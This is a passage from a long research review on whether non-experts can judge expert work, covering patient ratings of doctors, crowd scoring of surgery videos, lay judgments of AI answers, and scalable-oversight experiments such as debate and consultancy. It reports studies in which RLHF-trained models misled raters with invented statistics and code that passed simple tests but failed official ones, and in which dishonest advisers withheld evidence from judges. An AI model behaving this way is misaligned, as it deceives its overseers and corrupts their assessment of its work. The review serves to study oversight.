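A much larger study, *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018), compared patients' ratings of 1,142 doctors whom peers had chosen for a list of "America's Top Doctors" with ratings of about 40,000 others. The two groups' average ratings did not differ overall, but they did in four specialties, including family medicine and paediatrics. Selection for the list may depend partly on being well known, so it is a weaker measure of quality than patients' outcomes.

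### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a US survey in which 51,946 adults answered four questions about how well their doctors communicated and rated their health care from 0 to 10. Care for the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8 percent more in the following year than care for the least satisfied quarter. The researchers tracked deaths among 36,428 of these people for an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26 percent higher risk of dying than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for age, income, illness and earlier use of health care.

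One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that very ill people depend on and appreciate their doctors more. Fenton and colleagues considered this, but satisfied patients reported better health than dissatisfied ones, and leaving out the sickest people raised the difference in risk to 44 percent.

Hays objects that a 26 percent higher risk of death is implausibly large and describes a reanalysis of the same data by Xu and colleagues, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. If satisfied patients were dying because of their medical care, the extra deaths should be mainly from conditions that care can affect. Only 21 percent of the deaths were from such conditions. The most satisfied patients had a 23 percent higher risk of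 dying from these conditions and a 26 percent higher risk of dying from other causes, such as advanced pancreatic cancer. The 23 percent figure is very imprecise because it is based on about 270 deaths. Sorting deaths by whether care could have prevented them may also miss some that care caused.

The reanalysis also looked at each question separately. Only one answer, that the doctor always spent enough time with the patient, was significantly related to mortality. Doctors probably spend more time with seriously ill patients, including those who are ill in ways the survey didn't record.

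Other evidence suggests that unnecessary care may not improve patients' ratings. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients who received different amounts of care with little medical benefit. The groups that received more did not rate their care meaningfully better, and they complained more about appointments running late.

Fenton and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients increases their risk of death. It is even weaker evidence about whether patients can recognise a skilled doctor, since four of the five questions were about communication.

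### Why hospitals can give a different answer

Reviews that include hospital ratings find closer agreement between patients' ratings and clinical quality. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* that better patient experiences are associated with more of the recommended treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. Hays co-authored both this review and Chang's study, which found no link.

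*Elements of patient satisfaction* describes research in which patients who were happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, the public insurer Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at highly rated hospitals, mainly because it spent less on care after discharge and fewer patients were readmitted. Patients can judge some of what produces these results. For example, a patient who leaves hospital without understanding which pills to take knows that the explanation was bad, and may be readmitted within a week because of it.

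Hospital ratings also average many more opinions than doctors' ratings do. Suppose that 4 percent of the variation in patients' ratings comes from real differences between providers and the rest from patients' tastes and moods. Suppose also that providers' average ratings would correlate at 0.5 with clinical quality if each provider had unlimited reviews. Averages of 10 reviews, which a doctor might have online, will then correlate at only 0.27 with quality, while averages of 300, which a large hospital might have, will correlate at 0.48.

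But a correlation between hospitals may not help a patient choose a doctor. Imagine two hospitals with two surgeons each:

| Hospital | Surgeon | Average rating out of 5 | Complication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 4.6 | 2% |
| North | B | 4.8 | 4% |
| South | C | 4.0 | 6% |
| South | D | 4.2 | 8% |

The better-rated hospital is safer, perhaps because good management produces both polite staff and careful surgery. Within each hospital, however, the better-rated surgeon has more complications, so the ratings help patients choose a hospital but mislead them when they choose a surgeon there.

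Averages over whole organisations don't always show a link either. *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared audits of British mental health trusts with ratings from their patients. Satisfaction correlated at 0.21 with audited quality, which could be chance. Patients' ratings of how they were doing correlated at 0.33. The two figures are too close to establish that one question tracks quality better, but patients may plausibly be better at reporting their health than at judging their care.

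### Laypeople scoring surgery on video

The best evidence that laypeople can judge technical skill comes from studies in which they watch operations. *Crowd-Sourcing Assessment of Technical Skills (C-SATS)* describes an early test comparing ratings by expert surgeons with ratings by people recruited through Facebook and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first such studies, the surgeons being rated worked on practice materials, not living tissue.

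Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, in *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (2015), went a step further. Twelve surgeons, from novices to faculty, used a robot to sew up the bladders of live pigs. Seven expert surgeons and 50 Mechanical Turk workers scored each video without knowing who was operating. They used a form called GEARS, which asks for a mark from 1 to 5 on each of five skills:

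- using both hands together;
- judging depth;
- working efficiently;
- applying the right amount of force to tissue;
- controlling the robot.

The workers earned 75 cents per video. Before scoring, they watched two surgeons move blocks and had to pick the more skilled one. The researchers discarded the scores of anyone who got this wrong or failed an attention check, which left 487 of 600. The workers finished in under five hours, while the experts took 14 days. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.95.

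The lay raters were much better at ranking the surgeons than at judging how skilled each one was. They scored every video higher than the experts did, by an average of 3.7 points on a scale from 5 to 25. The experts gave their lowest-ranked surgeon 9.0, while the lay raters gave the same surgeon 15.5. A hospital that used lay scores to decide who was ready to operate could pass people whom the experts would fail.

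The skill gaps were also wide, which Holst and colleagues acknowledge may have made the differences easy to see. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.80 among the eight best surgeons. That is still high, but with so few surgeons the true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 0.96. Three of the researchers later held shares in a company that sells such ratings, though the company didn't exist when they collected the data.

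*Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on 12 practising surgeons removing cancerous prostates. Lay and peer ratings correlated at 0.78. Peer scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, but lay scores ranged only from 19.2 to 20.9. The two groups agreed most consistently on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons.

Lay raters did much worse in Denmark. Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, asked 149 volunteers from a patients' research panel to score 45 videos of prostate surgery on a simulator. The surgeons included five trainees who had never performed robotic surgery, five who were experienced with the robot but not with this operation, and five who specialised in it. After each video, the volunteers said whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them.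 They said yes to the trainees 49 percent of the time and to the specialists 52 percent.

The volunteers' scores reflected the surgeons' level of training somewhat better than their answers about trust did. On average, they scored the specialists higher than the trainees in all three parts of the operation, though only one difference was statistically significant. With five surgeons in each group, the study could detect only large differences. The two experts could tell trainees from specialists, but the researchers combined the experts' scores across all three parts, which made a difference easier to detect. Even the experts couldn't reliably distinguish the middle group from either of the others.

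### Ratings and complications

Agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are right. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, tested whether surgeons' ratings of other surgeons matched patients' results. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a gastric bypass, an operation for weight loss. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing whose it was. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. The lowest-rated quarter of surgeons had a complication rate of 14.5 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the highest-rated quarter. Their patients' death rates were 0.26 percent and 0.05 percent, respectively.

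This is strong evidence that surgeons can see important differences in each other's work. It also suggests that people with some expertise can recognise those with more, since most of the best surgeon's raters were presumably less skilled than that surgeon. But the comparison is between quarters of five surgeons each, so it doesn't show that peers could rank the top five correctly.

Skill may not be the only cause of the difference. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that surgeons with high ratings did about 157 bypasses a year, compared with about 53 for those with low ratings. Busy surgeons may also have more practised teams. A patient who can't judge the surgery could still ask how many of these operations a surgeon does each year.

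The link between surgeons' rated skill and patients' outcomes is weaker for sleeve gastrectomy, an easier operation. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, had peers rate 25 surgeons and found no significant correlation between skill and overall complications, though patients of the highly rated surgeons needed repeat operations less often (0.24 percent against 0.92 percent). Skill also seems to matter more for some results than others. After gastric bypass, the surgeon's rated skill made no difference to patients' weight loss a year later, according to the University of Michigan's *Study examines surgical skill and weight loss surgery success*.

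UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017) describes a smaller test of lay ratings, in which 285 crowd workers rated 29 practising surgeons. The highest-rated quarter of surgeons had fewer patients who were readmitted or needed a catheter replaced than the lowest-rated quarter, but no fewer with excess blood loss. This result doesn't depend on experts' opinions, but it is based on only 15 surgeons, and the outcomes may also reflect the hospital's aftercare.

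### Why the crowd can succeed

Averaging many raters explains a lot of the crowd's success. In Holst and colleagues' study, individual workers' scores for the same video typically varied by about 4 points around the average. Based on the published figures, a single worker's scores would have correlated with the experts' at only about 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the average of about 40 workers. But averaging didn't remove the crowd's shared tendency to score generously, and it can't add information the raters don't have. The Danish videos had 22 to 45 lay ratings each.

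The form probably helps by telling raters what to look at, but the Danish volunteers used nearly the same form and also had it explained to them. None of these studies compared raters with and without the form, so its effect is unknown.

Visible hand skill seems the most likely explanation for the rest. Anyone who has threaded a needle can recognise fumbling, wasted movements and tissue pulled too hard. Olsen and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used basic tasks, while a real operation also requires planning and dealing with complications. People judging a diagnosis or an AI system's medical advice have no hand movements to watch.

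Safe surgery also takes more than technical skill. In *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017) studied videos of gallbladder removals, in which the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to identify each structure before cutting. After a tutorial, lay raters' scores for this step correlated at 0.89 with experts' scores across 40 videos. Both groups gave top marks for technical skill to 16 of the videos, but the surgeon had completed the safety step adequately in only two of those. A rater who looked only at dexterity would have missed this, but someone who knew about the step could check it without being able to operate.

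Laypeople can therefore judge more of a surgeon's work when an expert has told them what to look for, but this may not help them choose between two excellent surgeons. In Ghani and colleagues' study, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated surgeons was only 1.7 points when the crowd scored them, compared with 5.9 when peers did. A better test would have laypeople rank only surgeons whom peers rate highly, using many videos of each, and compare that ranking with complications among each surgeon's patients.

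## How accurately people rate AI answers outside their own expertise

Someone reading an AI system's answer about a drug or a lease can judge it only by its text. Most experiments on how people judge such answers used now-outdated models, so the results are better evidence about the judges than about current AI.

### Half an hour with the web

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written to be hard for people outside the field, even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour on average. People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65 percent, or 74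 percent after allowing for errors identified afterwards.

Models have since overtaken both groups. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's 198 hardest questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, according to its *GPQA Diamond* (2026).

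Artificial Analysis compares these scores with the 65 percent that experts got and the 34 percent that non-experts got, but those figures are for the full question set. The Diamond subset includes only questions that the expert testers answered correctly and at most one in three non-experts did, so 65 percent probably understates how well specialists do on it.

GPQA measures how well people can find answers, but not how well they can judge someone else's. A rough estimate of how the two are related comes from assuming that judges mark an answer right when it matches their own. If errors are independent, a judge who gets 34 percent of four-option questions right will give a perfect set of 100 answers 34 marks, and a specialist's set with 65 right answers about 30. A real gap of 35 marks therefore shrinks to about 4. A non-expert could judge more accurately if a good explanation shows why an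 answer is right, but less accurately if a bad explanation is convincing.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how often bad explanations convince people, comparing small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a common training method, a second program learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and training then makes the model produce more of the kind of answer that gets high ratings.

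In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and try their own tests. The answer key for the reading questions came from people with no time limit, and the key for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

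Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it led people to approve their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
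| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first kind of training, the error rate of people's verdicts on the reading task rose from 42.9 percent to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but the students easily found its mistake.

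The way the model was trained makes the programming result less surprising. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study. A model trained this way will naturally get its programs past people who write simple tests. The reading result doesn't have this problem, since the rewards came from human ratings and votes. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

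This experiment also mainly reflects a lack of time rather than a lack of expertise. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read, and the raters had three minutes. The people who produced the answer key needed only enough time, with no special knowledge. Wen and colleagues point out that they didn't vary the raters' skill, so the study can't show whether professional programmers would have caught more of the mistakes.

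### Medical answers

In medicine, extra time may not help much if the reader doesn't know the subject. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had also answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate. The researchers classed 56 percent of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44 percent as low accuracy.

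The researchers then showed 96 people ten questions each, with one answer per question from either a doctor or GPT-3. Participants didn't know which had written it. They called 95 percent of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87 percent of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81 percent of the doctors' answers. Their average trust ratings for the three groups, in the same order, were 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

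The participants could hardly tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. If someone used only the participants' verdicts to choose between a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy answer, and tossed a coin when the verdicts matched, they would pick the better answer about 54 percent of the time. Readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did about equally badly with long explanations.

Physicians may have graded the AI's answers too harshly, so it is less worrying that people rated the low-accuracy ones as highly as doctors' answers. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one physician called it accurate and three called it possibly accurate, so some of these answers may have been fairly good. The physicians also seem to have known that the answers came from an AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers too, and gave the AI's answers much lower marks for accuracy. Six other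 physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference.

Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, rating their understanding at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. One doctor's reply about taping fingers has so many typing errors that it is hard to follow. Patients have some reason to mark down advice they can't understand, even if it is correct.

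### Legal answers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference for AI advice in law. They wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law and got answers from three lawyers and GPT-4o. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

Fifty people who didn't know who had written the advice rated the AI's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. When the researchers repeated this with 78 new people, the difference was smaller but still clear (7.08 against 6.82). Another fifty people, who were told the source, rated the two about equally. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to guess whether an AI or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59 percent of the time.

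Length can't explain this result. The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words compared with 170, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made readers more confident. The AI used more difficult language, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to hedge.

Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, so the preference doesn't show that people chose bad advice. But some of the answers differ in ways a layperson would struggle to judge. One person asks about a council that has rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o's answer is to comply. The lawyer explains that a fence within certain height limits usually needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who doesn't know planning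 law could find either answer plausible, and following the wrong one could mean giving up the fence unnecessarily or facing enforcement action.

### Advice from a model that is usually wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. The researchers asked about six small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The questions had definite answers, and participants could always decline to answer. A random subset had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

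When participants earned nothing for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and those with AI got 9.2 percent. In the only experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Those without AI declined to answer 17 percent of the questions in that experiment, which may have lowered their average. But even if they reported zero confidence every time they declined, their confidence in the answers they gave would have averaged only about 36.

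People without AI had some sense of what they didn't know. In the third round of experiments, they declined to answer 32 percent of the questions and were right on about 41 percent of those they attempted. People with AI declined only 2 percent and were right on about 11 percent of the rest.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Paid participants with AI got 14 to 17 percent of the questions right, compared with 7 to 11 percent for unpaid participants with AI and 27 to 33 percent for paid participants without it. In the first experiment, the averages imply that paid participants lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have made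 people more careful.

The experiments show that people who get no feedback rarely notice when an adviser is unreliable, because a wrong answer, such as the wrong colour for a football shirt, sounds just as plausible as the right one. The drop from 27 to 9 percent doesn't show how AI generally affects people's accuracy, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one.

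Trusting the model wasn't necessarily unreasonable, since someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects has reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to their own vague memory of a film. A non-expert who copied GPT-6 Astra's answers to the GPQA Diamond questions would score about 96 percent, far more than they would after half an hour of searching. Deferring to the model works very well on those questions but very badly on the film, and people can't tell which kind of case they are in by reading the answer.

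Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's 2026 experiments varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80 percent of the time. If they accepted right answers just as often, they couldn't tell the difference at all, but if they accepted nearly all the right answers, they were catching some of the mistakes.

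### Law professors as judges

If laypeople can't judge specialist answers, researchers can ask specialists instead. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how experts tested systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. One expert noticed that a system failed to account for two states being mutually exclusive, an error that takes knowledge of the field to spot. Another checked whether the system had referred to the correct sections of the paper, which a careful layperson could also do. Most of the experts preferred a system that says it can't answer to one that gives an unreliable answer.

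In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors of contract law judged answers to 40 questions that students might ask after class. The professors had written some of the answers, and the rest came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course's casebook. In each of 2,918 comparisons, a professor chose the answer they would rather give a student, without knowing where the answers came from. No professor judged their own answers.

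The sixteen professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. All of them preferred the models overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56 percent. Professors whose own answers did well preferred the models about as often as the others did.

Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid doing research. The answers are therefore a fair approximation of what a busy professor would say after class, but not of the best answer a professor can give. Even so, the most successful professor won about 51 percent of comparisons with the models. Longer answers also tended to win, although length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the models' advantage.

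Without an answer key, a preference shows which answer the judges think is better, and they could all be wrong. In this study, a key was possible for many of the questions, since half asked about cases, statutes or established doctrine, and professors had labelled many as having a clear answer. But nobody scored the answers as right or wrong. The nearest substitute for an accuracy score is how often the judges flagged an answer as harmful to a student's learning, which they did for 3.5 percent of the models' answers and 12.1 percent of the professors'. Since contract law is the judges' own field, this is fairly good evidence that the models made fewer obvious mistakes than professors writing in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about subtle mistakes that most professors would also make.

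Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard, because two judges who saw the same pair of answers agreed more often than the models' win rate required. But that required rate is the lowest mathematically possible, so it is easy to exceed. If every judge had picked Gemini's answer at random 76 percent of the time, any two would have agreed about 63 percent of the time. The judges actually agreed about 65 percent of the time on hypothetical cases and questions about doctrine, 68 percent on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 77 percent on questions of policy. Only the policy figure is far above 63 percent, and even that may reflect a shared taste for a certain kind of answer rather than an ability to recognise the better argument.

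The researchers also ranked newer models, but used another AI, Llama 4 Maverick, as the judge. It had agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every model above the average professor. This ranking extends the professors' preferences to stronger models, but it doesn't test whether professors would notice the difference between those models, or whether the answers they prefer are more likely to be correct.

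### What the experiments share and lack

| Study | Who judged | Independent answer key | Did judges' expertise vary? | Did the AI answers' quality vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Readers and programming students | Yes | No | Very little, but their persuasiveness did |
| Shekar and colleagues | Laypeople | Physicians' opinions | Only in a small side experiment | Yes |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Laypeople | No | No | Not measured |
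| Marcoccia and colleagues | Laypeople | Yes | No | No, nearly all were wrong |
| Salinas and colleagues | Law professors | No | Only among professors | Not measured |

None of these studies had people with different levels of expertise judge the same answers from weaker and stronger models, then checked their judgments against an independent answer key. The studies therefore can't show how quickly a judge's accuracy falls as the gap between the model's ability and the judge's grows, or how much training in the subject would help. Comparing the studies doesn't solve this, because their tasks, time limits and questions all differ.

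Another weakness of the comparisons with human experts is that the experts couldn't do much of what makes them useful. The doctors replied on a website, the lawyers worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a short summary, and the professors had three minutes. A real client can ask a lawyer what a term means or mention a fact that changes the advice.

The models' progress also makes people's ratings harder to interpret. Suppose a layperson approves 95 percent of right answers and 87 percent of wrong ones, the rates at which participants in Shekar and colleagues' study approved their two groups of answers. If the model is right 56 percent of the time, about 58 percent of the approved answers will be right. If it is right 96 percent of the time, about 96 percent of them will be. The layperson's approval then looks like a reliable sign of a correct answer, but only because the model makes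 fewer mistakes, and the layperson still approves 87 percent of those.

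## Whether AI assistance makes human judges more accurate

A person who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right might judge it better with help, including help from an AI. Researchers test this by assisting people who lack the knowledge to answer the questions themselves, then scoring their verdicts against an answer key. Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated.

### Questioning a chatbot

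In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call this design "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants get no help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts and let participants question a chatbot however they liked.

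One task used four-option exam questions from MMLU. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which is not enough time to read it.

| Task | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

The results for each task come from only four people. A fifth scored 84 percent alone on the exam questions, and another scored 89 percent on the stories. The researchers excluded both because they beat the model, and the design requires people who need help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the model, which isn't possible for someone assessing answers that nobody has checked.

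In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. The 2026 conference version adds that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

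Simple arithmetic supports this. People would score 57.2 percent alone if they knew about 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest. The model was also right 57.2 percent of the time when asked directly. If people had kept the answers they knew and copied the model's direct answers to the other questions, they would have scored about 76 percent, almost exactly their actual score. This assumes that people could tell which answers they knew, and that the model did equally well on the questions they couldn't answer. The message counts are weaker evidence, since people ask more about harder questions.

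Copying the model in this way doesn't require being able to spot its mistakes, and it becomes less useful as models improve. The same people would reach about 97 percent accuracy with a model that is right 95 percent of the time, and they would add nothing to a model that already had all their knowledge.

The story questions are better evidence that people can check a model's work. Participants couldn't already know the answers, and longer conversations weren't associated with lower accuracy. Some participants asked the model for quotations and then looked for them in the text. But this kind of checking works only when the judge has the source and can understand it.

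### One adviser or two

In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, somewhat like the advisers in Deception Chess.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judge couldn't. The advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The researchers also tested both methods with GPT-4 as the adviser.

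*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with only AI models as advisers and both people and AI models as judges.

| Study | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
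| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate probably helps because a dishonest adviser can't easily hide evidence from an opponent who has read the same story. In Michael and colleagues' study, a dishonest adviser had withheld a key passage in about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who answers "50 percent" at the start scores −1, and one who is 95 percent sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. They were right in 74 percent of those consultancies, but would have scored better on average by answering "50 percent"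 at the start.

A more persuasive adviser can make consultancy worse. Khan and colleagues had models write several arguments and submit the one most likely to persuade. As lone advisers became more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debate, however, more persuasive advisers made the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues didn't test this with human judges. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges did worse with skilled human advisers than with GPT-4, which was bad at lying, but the difference could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues provide stronger evidence about people. In their experiment, training a model to win approval led readers to accept more of its wrong answers.

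People usually have opinions about a public controversy before they judge it, unlike judges of an unfamiliar story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a trial in which people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, both groups judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy, though debate helped people with mainstream views more. After consultancy, people with mainstream views often became more confident even when they were still wrong.

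### Missing information and missing skill

Judges in the story experiments lack information because they haven't read the story, but they could understand it if they did. Genuine quotations solve that problem, but they don't solve the problem of a judge who can't understand the information, such as a patient who reads a surgeon's notes and may have all the information but still not understand it. Khan and colleagues also warn that without genuine quotations, a dishonest adviser could invent a different story.

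Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate between AI advisers on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. When only the advisers could see an article, debate usually helped, but judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. On questions in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the advisers, debate helped little or not at all. Of the judges weaker than the advisers, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, did worse.

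Kenton and colleagues also tested an adviser that argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people use AI. Judges found a lone adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

### The deference baseline

In a typical consultancy experiment, researchers have the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right half the time. Real models are right much more often on many subjects. A method of helping judges should therefore make them more accurate than they would be if they accepted every answer the model gave.

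Suppose a model answers a share q of two-option questions correctly. A judge changes a share x of its right answers and a share c of its wrong ones. The judge beats deference only if

c / x > q / (1 − q).

If a model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge reviewing its answers will be more accurate than the model alone only if they correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoil right ones. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the first rate must be more than 19 times the second. The 84 percent accuracy in Michael and colleagues' debates would improve on a model that is right 75 percent of the time, but not on one that is right 90 percent.

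Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than by simply accepting an AI model's answers. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

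The conversations raised participants' accuracy from about 56 percent to 69 percent, according to the researchers' statistical model. Their actual final accuracy was 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by copying the AI's original answers, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The participants correctly answered 72 (37.5 percent) of the 192 questions the model had originally got wrong. But their overall accuracy implies that they wrongly answered about 100 (nearly 18 percent) of the 576 it had got right. They therefore corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate at which they replaced right ones with wrong ones. Because the model had got three times as many questions right as wrong, they needed three times the rate to match its accuracy.

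That is still better than chance, since changing 18 percent of the answers at random would have corrected only 18 percent of the mistakes. In 40 of the 72 cases, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to find the mistake.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, the arguments helped when the model was wrong. This result fits Kenton and colleagues' results with AI judges, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

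Overall accuracy isn't always the right test of a judge. If accepting a wrong answer could injure someone and rejecting a right one only means asking an expert, a judge who catches more mistakes may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls somewhat. Always accepting the AI's answer catches no mistakes, so the judge should then be compared with other ways of choosing which answers to recheck, such as picking those where the model's confidence score is lowest.

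### More time and a search engine

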